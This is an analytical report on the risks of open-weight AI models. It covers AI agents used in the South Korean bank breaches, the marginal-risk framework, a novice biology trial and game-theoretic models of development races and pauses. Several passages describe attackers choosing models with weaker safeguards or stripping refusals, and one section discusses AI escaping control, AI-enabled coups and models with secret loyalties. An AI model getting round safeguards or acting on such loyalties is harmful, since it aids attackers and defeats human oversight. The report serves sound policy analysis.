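American efforts to stop distillation and limit Chinese access to chips could also reduce the supply. Three American security agencies stated in September that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. American developers are trying to stop this, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a sudden threat to methods that Chinese companies have long relied on. If the House committees are right that much of China's progress depends on distillation, the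 best open models could fall further behind even if every company kept publishing. Chip controls have a less predictable effect. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, as CNAS notes. A moderate shortage of chips gives a company a reason to let others run its model, but a severe shortage may leave it without a model that others would want to run.

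A Chinese government decision to restrict open releases would be the most abrupt change, because it could stop Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai from releasing open models at the same time. When Meta became more cautious, Chinese companies, which answered to a different government, were ready to replace it. It is less clear who would replace the Chinese companies. Mistral is the most obvious candidate outside China and the United States. In the United States, Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models, but the projects it funds at Ai2 are still well behind the frontier.

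Companies would probably stop releasing their largest open models first. They can keep publishing small ones for attention and goodwill, as Meta does, while selling access to the rest. If nobody published anything better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, its lag on the index that Raschka uses would grow from about three months in early December 2026 to about nine by the following June. But everyone who had downloaded it, including anyone who wanted to use it for an attack, would still have it.

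## What harm has come from capable models outside their developers' control?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over what people do with them. People have used open models to make sexual images of women and children, and in the autumn of 2026 someone used them to attack South Korean financial firms. But people misuse closed models too, and both kinds of crime are older than generative AI. Showing that a release caused harm therefore requires evidence that there would have been less harm without it.

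### What a developer gives up

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. It also improved its detection of similar attacks.

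If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no developer would have seen its requests, and the victims would have had to detect the attack themselves. A provider that serves many accounts can notice a pattern across them. It can also ban accounts, which is less effective because an attacker can open another, but a ban does interrupt the attacker's work.

When someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix the problem for every user at once. With an open model, attackers can keep the old version or remove its refusals.

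Being able to withdraw a model matters most when its developer discovers late that it is more dangerous than tests suggested. OpenAI could deactivate the model involved in the Hugging Face breach, but Z.ai could not deactivate GLM-5.3.

In practice the difference is smaller than this suggests. Anthropic acted only after the group had got into several organisations. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can monitor and ban customers if they want to. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart, including the loss of monitoring and the inability to withdraw a model. The other three are broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run a model locally, which also produce most of the benefits.

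### The test of marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose a way to decide how much of a harm open release is responsible for. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning what open models add once those defences have done their work.
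5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model can write thousands of convincing fraudulent emails, but so can a closed model, and email filters also check the sender and the links, which better prose doesn't disguise. A study showing only that an open model writes good fraudulent emails is therefore little evidence that open models have increased fraud.

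Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to say how much open models added to the risk. In their own analysis of two threats, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for sexual images made without consent. The judgement about software flaws is now old. In 2024 no open model could complete an attack on a simulated network, but Kimi K3 has since done so in government tests.

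The answer also depends on the baseline against which a new model is judged. If each developer compares its model only with the open models already available, every release may seem to add little risk, but ten releases that each raised the risk by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6. A regulator would need to assess the risk added by open models as a group as well as by the latest one.

### The attacks in South Korea

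The first leak came to light on 30 September 2026. The next day Shinhan Bank reported that intruders had obtained data on about 25,000 customers, including names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank then reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89 (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). By 6 October police had assigned 28 investigators, and President Lee Jae Myung had said there were signs that AI agents took part in at least some of the attacks.

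The number of victims kept rising:

| Date in 2026 | Firms with leaks | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | 7 | 66,000 people and 2,200 company records |
| 5 October | 7 | More than 67,000 people |
| 6 October | At least 7 | At least 68,000 people |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records |
| 28 October | 20 | No total |
| 3 November | 37 | About 473,000 records |

The first three counts hardly differ. The earliest is from a Korean news report, *금융사 7곳 뚫렸다… 개인 6만6천명·법인 2200건 정보 유출* (예, 2026), which lists 66,000 people and 2,200 corporate cases separately. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) gives the count for the following day. The 68,000 people reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) may be the sum of the two figures in the first report.

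From 14 October the totals are in records, and one person can have several. *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (Jun, 2026) counts only the 20 firms whose names were public. The figure of 37 covers every firm that had reported a breach to the authorities, and this difference in coverage explains much of the jump within a week. *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (도, 2026) lists four banks, ten electronic payment firms and three cryptocurrency businesses among the 37. There were also new intrusions, including one at Daishin Securities, which first detected suspicious access on 17 October and lost data on 38,490 customers.

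*South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story from 9 October in Claims Journal, gives a different figure of at least nine banks, which counts targets whether or not they lost data. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, for example, had detected attempts but confirmed no leak. *은행권 해킹 도미노···국책은행 산은도 고객정보 유출 가능성* (노, 2026) reports that by 4 December at least eight banks had reported actual or suspected leaks. Three of these had come forward since late November, and a fourth, the state-run Korea Development Bank, was still investigating. It is unclear whether the later cases are related to the October attacks.

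Reports also conflict about what leaked. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) reports that the regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), ruled out leaks of names, national identification numbers and account numbers. According to 도's account of the same briefing, all three leaked, but account passwords did not. 도 is probably right, because the FSC had already confirmed in mid-October that names and identification numbers were among the stolen data.

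Thieves also took about 1 billion won ($745,000), mainly from accounts where small cryptocurrency, payment and online lending firms pooled their customers' money. The authorities knew of no losses to individual customers at that point. They had also received no reports of phone scams using the stolen data by 6 November, according to 이 (2026), in *금융권 해킹 2차 피해 아직 없어···특별대응기간, 연말까지 연장*.

These breaches were small by South Korean standards. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) compares them with a breach in June that affected nearly 40 million users of the streaming service Tving, and one in 2025 that affected 33 million users of the retailer Coupang. The attacks on banks were more alarming because so many firms lost data within days.

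Bank customers may have reacted too. Demand deposits at the five largest banks, which include Woori and NH NongHyup, fell about 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. The timing alone doesn't show that the breaches caused the drop, since balances in such accounts also rise and fall with paydays and investment opportunities.

### The tool and the models

The American security company CrowdStrike found servers that the attacker had used, with some of the files open to anyone. It described them on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). ARTEX is an open-source agent that a Chinese engineer wrote to test network security. It needs a separate model to direct it.

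The attacker connected ARTEX to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, for most of the work, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with the open-weight GLM-5.3 and with Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI.

Anthropic's role is less certain. Claims Journal reports that the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. However, Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, can run on other companies' models, and Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish which model powered the remaining sessions. Another model running in Claude Code may therefore have done some of what reporters attribute to Claude.

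CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The files include a draft résumé that may be the attacker's, but its details are inconsistent. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that police were still considering whether the attacker was an individual or an organised group. Most of the 28 internet addresses they had identified were used to hide where the attacks came from.

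CrowdStrike's evidence covers one campaign from late September to early October, and the company could not confirm how many organisations it affected. A week later, the FSC was still investigating whether the breaches shared an attacker and whether AI had played a part (도, 2026, *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*). The 473,000 records are the total for every breach that firms had reported since 30 September, and attributing them all to ARTEX or to AI would be a mistake.

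### How much did open models add?

The pace of these attacks seems new, though hackers could steal data from South Korean companies before this software existed. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, thinks human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. His estimate, which is not a measurement, suggests that AI made a difference, but it doesn't show that *open* AI in particular did.

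The existing defences were poor. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that by 8 October the FSC had reviewed 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 of them (23%). Common problems included missing security updates, neglected systems that manufacturers no longer supported, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. The FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, admitted the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Another professor, Hwang Suk-jin, said the intruders had entered through supporting networks, which banks protect less well than their core systems.

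The published results don't show how many of the hacked firms were among the 130. Still, if an attack succeeds because a firm hasn't installed an update, a less capable model might have managed it too, and so might a patient human. The open models' contribution was then mostly to make it cheap to try many firms at once. A firm could also have prevented this kind of attack without any new technology, which lowers the marginal risk at the fifth step of the test. (It hardly helps the customers of firms that didn't.)

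Even if DeepSeek had kept V4.1-Flash closed, the attacker could still have used a closed model such as Grok, or perhaps Claude. These models might have refused some requests, and their developers might have banned the account. But Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests that a determined group can make some progress before that happens.

CrowdStrike also thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models, rather than by downloading the weights. If the reseller passed requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could in principle have seen them and cut off the account, as a closed developer could. If the reseller ran its own copy of the weights, DeepSeek had no such power, and the loss of control after release mattered. It is unclear from the reports which the reseller did.

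The session histories that CrowdStrike recovered could show whether closed models refused requests that an open model then carried out. We would learn much more from that than from the presence of an open model on the attacker's server.

The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that by 9 October ARTEX's developer had made the project closed-source and its public page had disappeared. People who already had copies kept them. On 17 October CrowdStrike began to see ARTEX in another campaign, which its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes to a China-linked group. The group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

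Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage that Bot Mutiny summarises cites confirmation from a government or a victim, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. But if its account is right, withdrawing the tool did not stop a capable group from using it about a week later, and withdrawing a model's weights would not prevent such use either.

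### Sexual images made with open models

The case against open release is stronger for image models. In August 2022 the British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Users soon adapted it to produce sexual images, including images of children and of real adults who had not agreed to them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to imitate particular individuals. Of these variants, 96% depicted women. Users had downloaded the variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Many of the creators clearly intended them for making sexual images, though not every download leads to one.

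The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Its analysts have seen offenders discuss adapting freely available models. But the total doesn't separate open models from closed ones, and part of the increase may come from more searching.

On the test's second step, some risk already existed. People had faked nude photographs with editing software for decades, and an app called DeepNude automated the process in 2019, but the faking took either skill or a single-purpose tool. Existing defences also work badly against new images, because websites detect known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, and a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file.

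Open weights provided a capability that was hard to get elsewhere, because most closed image services refuse such requests and don't let customers retrain the model on photographs of a chosen person. That is why Kapoor and colleagues could find a considerable marginal risk here in 2024, when the research on other threats was too thin to judge.

A closed service can do the same kind of damage, and faster. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok was built into the social network X, so users needed no technical skill. xAI then restricted the feature under pressure from several governments.

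Nobody could restrict the open models in that way. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face within weeks, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025). A hosted model with careless safeguards may cause more harm in a week than an open one, but its owner can stop most of that harm in a day.

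### The novice biology trial

Biological weapons are the most serious harm that people fear from open models. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with relevant laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups then attempted, in a real laboratory, tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

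Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (about 7%) completed the core set of tasks, which is not a meaningful difference.

Weaker evidence suggested that AI helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hindered the work, to 2.6 times.

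The trial meets the marginal-risk test unusually well because it compared AI with what people could already find online. Many earlier studies had tested only whether a model could answer dangerous questions. But because so few people in either group finished, the trial could detect only a large effect on completion. With groups of this size, AI would have had to raise the completion rate from about 7% to more than 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

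The trial's date is a greater limitation. It used the best models of mid-2025, which are well over a year behind the leaders of December 2026. Open models trail the leaders by about four to ten months on most general measures, so the best open models have probably passed those in the trial. Someone who downloads one today may get better help than any of the participants did, and may also have more practice at using AI or some laboratory training. We can't tell from its results how much these differences would matter. The trial does show that a model can score highly on biology questions without making a beginner competent at the bench, where much of the difficulty is in doing the work by hand.

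### Which harms can open release explain?

The evidence is good enough to say that open image models have increased the amount of sexual imagery made without consent. Nobody knows by how much, but the thousands of downloadable models of particular people could not exist without open weights. It is also reasonably well established that criminals and spies use open language models in real attacks, although that claim relies heavily on CrowdStrike.

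Open models plausibly made the South Korean attacks larger or cheaper. The attacker chose one for most of the work, presumably for a reason such as its price or weaker safeguards. The case for blaming open release will become stronger if future attackers use open models against well-defended firms, or for requests that closed models demonstrably refuse. This could happen fairly soon, since GLM-5.3 can now build complete attacks on its own.

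Nothing published so far shows that the South Korean attacks would have been impossible without open weights, or that AI was behind all 37 firms' losses. There is also no public evidence that an open model has helped anyone make a biological weapon. The trial gives some reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 would have turned many beginners into capable virologists, but assessing the models that people can download now would take a new trial.

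## Does a larger number of developers make disaster more likely?

People who want to limit frontier AI to a few developers worry mainly about an irreversible disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. No such disaster has happened, so the dispute is mostly theoretical. Two models that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed with colleagues suggest that more developers usually mean more danger. Both rest on assumptions that may not hold, and neither includes the danger of leaving so much power with a few companies.

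### Why teams in a race cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Only the winner's AI matters, and a careless winner may cause a disaster. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
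- *µ* is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

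In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a small amount, *ε*:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), which is *se*. The team therefore gains *εse*/*µ*.
3. It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it *ε*/*n*.
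4. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams make disaster more likely because of the third step. A team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it risks little by being reckless but gains just as much.

Enmity and the number of teams appear in this formula only as a product, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Developers who cooperate, as in open collaboration, could therefore be safer than a smaller number of hostile rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technologies, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects.

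### What teams know about their rivals

Real developers know quite a lot about each other, partly because they publish benchmark scores. In the model, this knowledge is usually bad for safety.

When every team's capability is public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then the probability that its AI succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and if the leader is any safer than that, the second team will want to overtake it. The average gap between the top two teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as the number of teams *n* grows.

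The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

These results show that knowledge of rivals matters most when there are few teams. They aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies.

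There are exceptions. If enmity (*e*) and *µ* are both low, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. Only weak teams cut safety in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the probability of disaster falls from 2.1% for two teams to 0.5% for five, then rises to 3.8% for ten and 46% for twenty.

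Someone who downloads a finished model isn't racing to build one, so they don't count as a team. And when capabilities are public, only the top two teams affect how safe the leader is. One new developer close to the leader could therefore add a lot of this kind of danger, while a hundred who are clearly behind would add none.

However, the model ends when one developer wins. In reality, one developer might handle a dangerous capability safely and another might release it a few months later.

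### One mistaken release is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group without rivalry, in which everyone wants what is best for the world but people make mistakes about what that is.

Suppose that *n* developers each have a model whose release would do more harm than good. Each judges the matter independently and mistakenly thinks release is safe with probability *p*. The model stays unreleased only if all of them judge correctly, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one developer releases it is therefore:

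*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one harmful release is about 5% with five developers and 39% with fifty. Developers also face such decisions repeatedly. If five developers each face four, the chance is 18%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harming democratic debate. Their motives may have been good, but one group's decision to publish was enough to override every other group's decision to keep the secret.

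Developers can reduce the danger by changing how they decide. In the paper's worked example, the release has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who releases whenever the estimate is above zero will make a mistake 16% of the time. The same assumptions give these results for four developers:

| How the four decide | Chance of the harmful release |
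|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 50% |
| Each acts only if its own estimate is above 1 | 9% |
| They share their estimates and follow the average | 2% |

The higher threshold makes sense because a developer who finds that nobody else would release the model has probably overestimated its value. The threshold works without any communication, but developers need some idea of how many others face the same choice. Sharing estimates works better here because independent errors partly cancel out. But sharing isn't always possible, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may itself be dangerous to share. People may also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

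The chance of a release also depends on whether developers make the same mistakes. If all fifty rely on one test that wrongly passes a dangerous model 1% of the time, the chance of a release is 1%, compared with 39% if they judge independently. With five independent tests, each used by ten developers, it is about 5%. A shared test can therefore reduce the risk even if it is no more accurate than the separate tests it replaces, but averaging developers' opinions will not correct a mistake they all make.

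Real developers also differ in how careful they are, and one careless newcomer can add almost as much risk as many careful ones. If a developer with a 30% chance of misjudging the release joins five who each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it rises from 5% to 33%. Adding 45 more careful developers instead would raise it to 39%.

### When acting alone is a good thing

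An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted against the majority have often done a great deal of good. Its examples are Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted hand-washing. Bostrom and colleagues concede it is unclear whether a general rule against acting alone would have helped in the past.

Having more developers also makes useful releases more likely. Suppose a model would do much more good than harm, but each developer has an independent 30% chance of wrongly withholding it. With two developers, both will withhold it 9% of the time. With five, all of them will do so only 0.2% of the time. Whether this benefit outweighs the greater chance of a harmful release depends on how much damage the worst release could do.

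Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials exist to catch those effects. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare extreme risks, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. The curse applies more strongly to published weights than to hosted models, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model if later tests go badly but can't recall weights once they are published.

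### If one user could cause a catastrophe

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is about the users of a technology as well as its developers. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could.

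One kind of black ball is a weapon of mass destruction that is easy to make. Suppose each person who has the means to make one has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. With a thousand such people, the chance of an attack is about 0.1% a year, but with ten million, there would be about ten attacks a year. Once the technology was available, good norms among developers would help little, because a few people could still cause a disaster even if almost everyone behaved well.

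Kembery similarly argues that if nuclear weapons had been easier to develop, controlling them in ways that people find ethically acceptable would have been much harder. Bostrom's remedies include far more intensive policing and stronger global governance, which could make tyranny easier.

The hypothesis is conditional, and it doesn't show that any particular AI model is a black ball. A model can give instructions, but its user may still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that this was a real obstacle for users of mid-2025 models, though nobody knows how long it will last.

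### Openness in the short and long term

Publishing weights is only one form of openness. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers other forms, such as openness about science, source code, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom expects the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly good for society. The long-term effects are harder to judge, partly because the judgment depends on how much weight one gives future generations compared with people alive today.

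Openness about safety measures and goals seems good on either view. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could leave developers closer together in the race around the time very advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that took extra time or limited performance.

For example, a company with a six-month lead can spend three months on safety and still be ahead. If its rivals can use all its methods and are only one month behind, the same delay puts it two months behind them. This is like having a smaller Δ in the race model. Research that reduces how much safety work slows a team down has the opposite effect.

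A developer could therefore publish its safety methods and keep its training methods secret, but some methods are both. A better way to make a model follow instructions, for example, might make it safer and more useful to customers.

### The danger of having only a few developers

Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026) that people wrongly believe they must choose between concentrating power in a few laboratories and spreading powerful models without safety oversight. They accept that the safety concerns are legitimate. But the companies that know most about the dangers also profit from rules that keep competitors out, and governments have few independent experts to consult. The companies also decide which outside evaluators may examine their models and how much they may publish.

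Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with nuclear weapons. Governments kept the designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. With AI, fewer and fewer people outside the companies understand how the most capable models work. Asawa and Gonzalez propose new public-interest institutions with access to frontier knowledge, an idea close to Konwinski's research commons. These institutions would not have to publish every model's weights.

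A more extreme danger is that a small group could use AI to seize power, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coup leaders have traditionally needed help from many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check. The paper warns about systems that obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities useful for taking power, such as hacking or designing weapons.

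Having more developers directly reduces the problem of exclusive access. It protects much less against a president whose own army uses obedient AI. Open weights would let outsiders look for secret loyalties in a model, but the experiments with Olmo suggest that current tools can miss them.

How well other developers can guard against one group's exclusive access also depends on how far behind they are. Several companies with equally capable models could counter one another, but many developers with last year's models might not be able to stop a leader who needs only a few months of superiority, especially if AI is speeding up the leader's research. Open models that trail the frontier are therefore a weaker protection against a coup than rival companies at the frontier, though they offer some protection if the leader needs longer.

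Concentration also makes it easier for one error to reach everyone. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia described a world with one dominant model and a single point of failure as extremely fragile. Nvidia has a financial interest in this view, since it would sell more chips in a world with many developers. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious hidden fault in a given year. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that the fault affects everyone. If users are split evenly among ten independent models, the chance that at least one is faulty is almost 10%, but each fault affects only a tenth of the users.

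The average number of people affected is the same in both cases, but with ten models a failure that hits everyone at once becomes extremely unlikely. This is a good reason to want more developers if the harm falls mainly on a model's own users, as with bad medical advice or a service that stops working, but not if a single faulty model could harm the whole world. Real models also aren't independent. Many are versions of the same few base models or were trained on outputs from the same teacher model, so they may share faults.

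### Do many rivals keep a dangerous one in check?

Supporters of a balance of power hope that well-behaved developers and users will stop the dangerous ones. Suppose *N* actors have a powerful model, a fraction *q* of them will use it for an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability *a*. The expected number of successful attacks is:

*N* × *q* × *a*

If a hundred actors include one attacker with a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. A thousand actors with the same fraction of attackers would include ten. The larger group is safer only if the additional defenders bring each attacker's chance of success below 1%. This could happen, but it takes more than defenders outnumbering attackers, because the ratio is the same in both groups.

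How much the defenders help depends on the type of attack. In computer security, one person who finds a flaw can help protect everyone who installs the repair, but many South Korean financial firms had not kept their systems up to date. Rival political groups with good AI might also be able to expose or resist an attempted coup.

Defence seems much harder against biological weapons. One person could release a pathogen however many others use the same model responsibly, and vaccines and protective equipment take time to produce even if AI helps design them. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), thinks it plausible that the risk of a biological catastrophe will rise significantly as AI makes the relevant abilities more widely available, and that defences may not improve fast enough to compensate.

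Deterrence also becomes harder as more groups gain a capability. Investigators have a short list of suspects if only three governments have it, but if thousands of groups do, an attacker is more likely to remain unknown and has less reason to fear retaliation.

The balance-of-power argument is therefore strongest for threats from a dominant company or government, which others can see and resist. It's weakest for attacks that a small group can prepare in secret and that need to succeed only once. Allowing more frontier developers but restricting the release of dangerous biological capabilities would account for both points.

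### Why a few developers can slow down more easily

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support work with other countries on technical methods and rules that would let people control its pace. Willison reports that 1,324 people had signed by 2 August.

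Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than an immediate one, because no company or country can slow down alone without risking its position. A company can still stop briefly. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own training.

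Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and signed the letter, thinks the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith instead imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50% if our country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly.

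If one country is racing, the other has a reason to race too. But if one is going slowly, the other would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction by racing, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries can therefore be content to go slowly as long as each trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will race can be self-fulfilling, and that the reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

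More developers make that trust harder to establish. If each has an independent 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all of them keep to it is 81% with four developers but only 13% with forty. One refusal can spoil the agreement, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Checking compliance also gets harder, because the number of pairs that might distrust each other rises from six with four developers to 780 with forty.

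The letter shows how concentrated the field was. Of the 1,134 signatories on the publication-day list posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,116 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, commented that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that competition with China was the greater threat. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. But Hajdari saw no sign that month that Beijing wanted to slow down.

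Even a few companies in one country face legal obstacles to cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that fear of competition law may discourage them from working together, since an agreement to limit what they produce can look like a cartel. Felstead proposes new laws or official guidance to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws have nonetheless called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development, in a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

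Coordination can also make concentration worse. Luke Drago of the start-up Thinking Machines signed "Pacing the Frontier" but warned that many proposals for a slowdown would centralise control of AI. Carlsmith shares this concern but worries less about ordinary national regulation. An aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft without building any itself, and airlines can still choose among several manufacturers. There is no such neutral authority between countries, so whichever government or joint project had the most powerful AI might end up controlling a slowdown.

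### What late followers do to a pause

A pause by the leading developers gives others time to catch up. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, because fewer people would be working on new algorithms and they would have less compute for experiments. It might also speed up if AI does more of the research.

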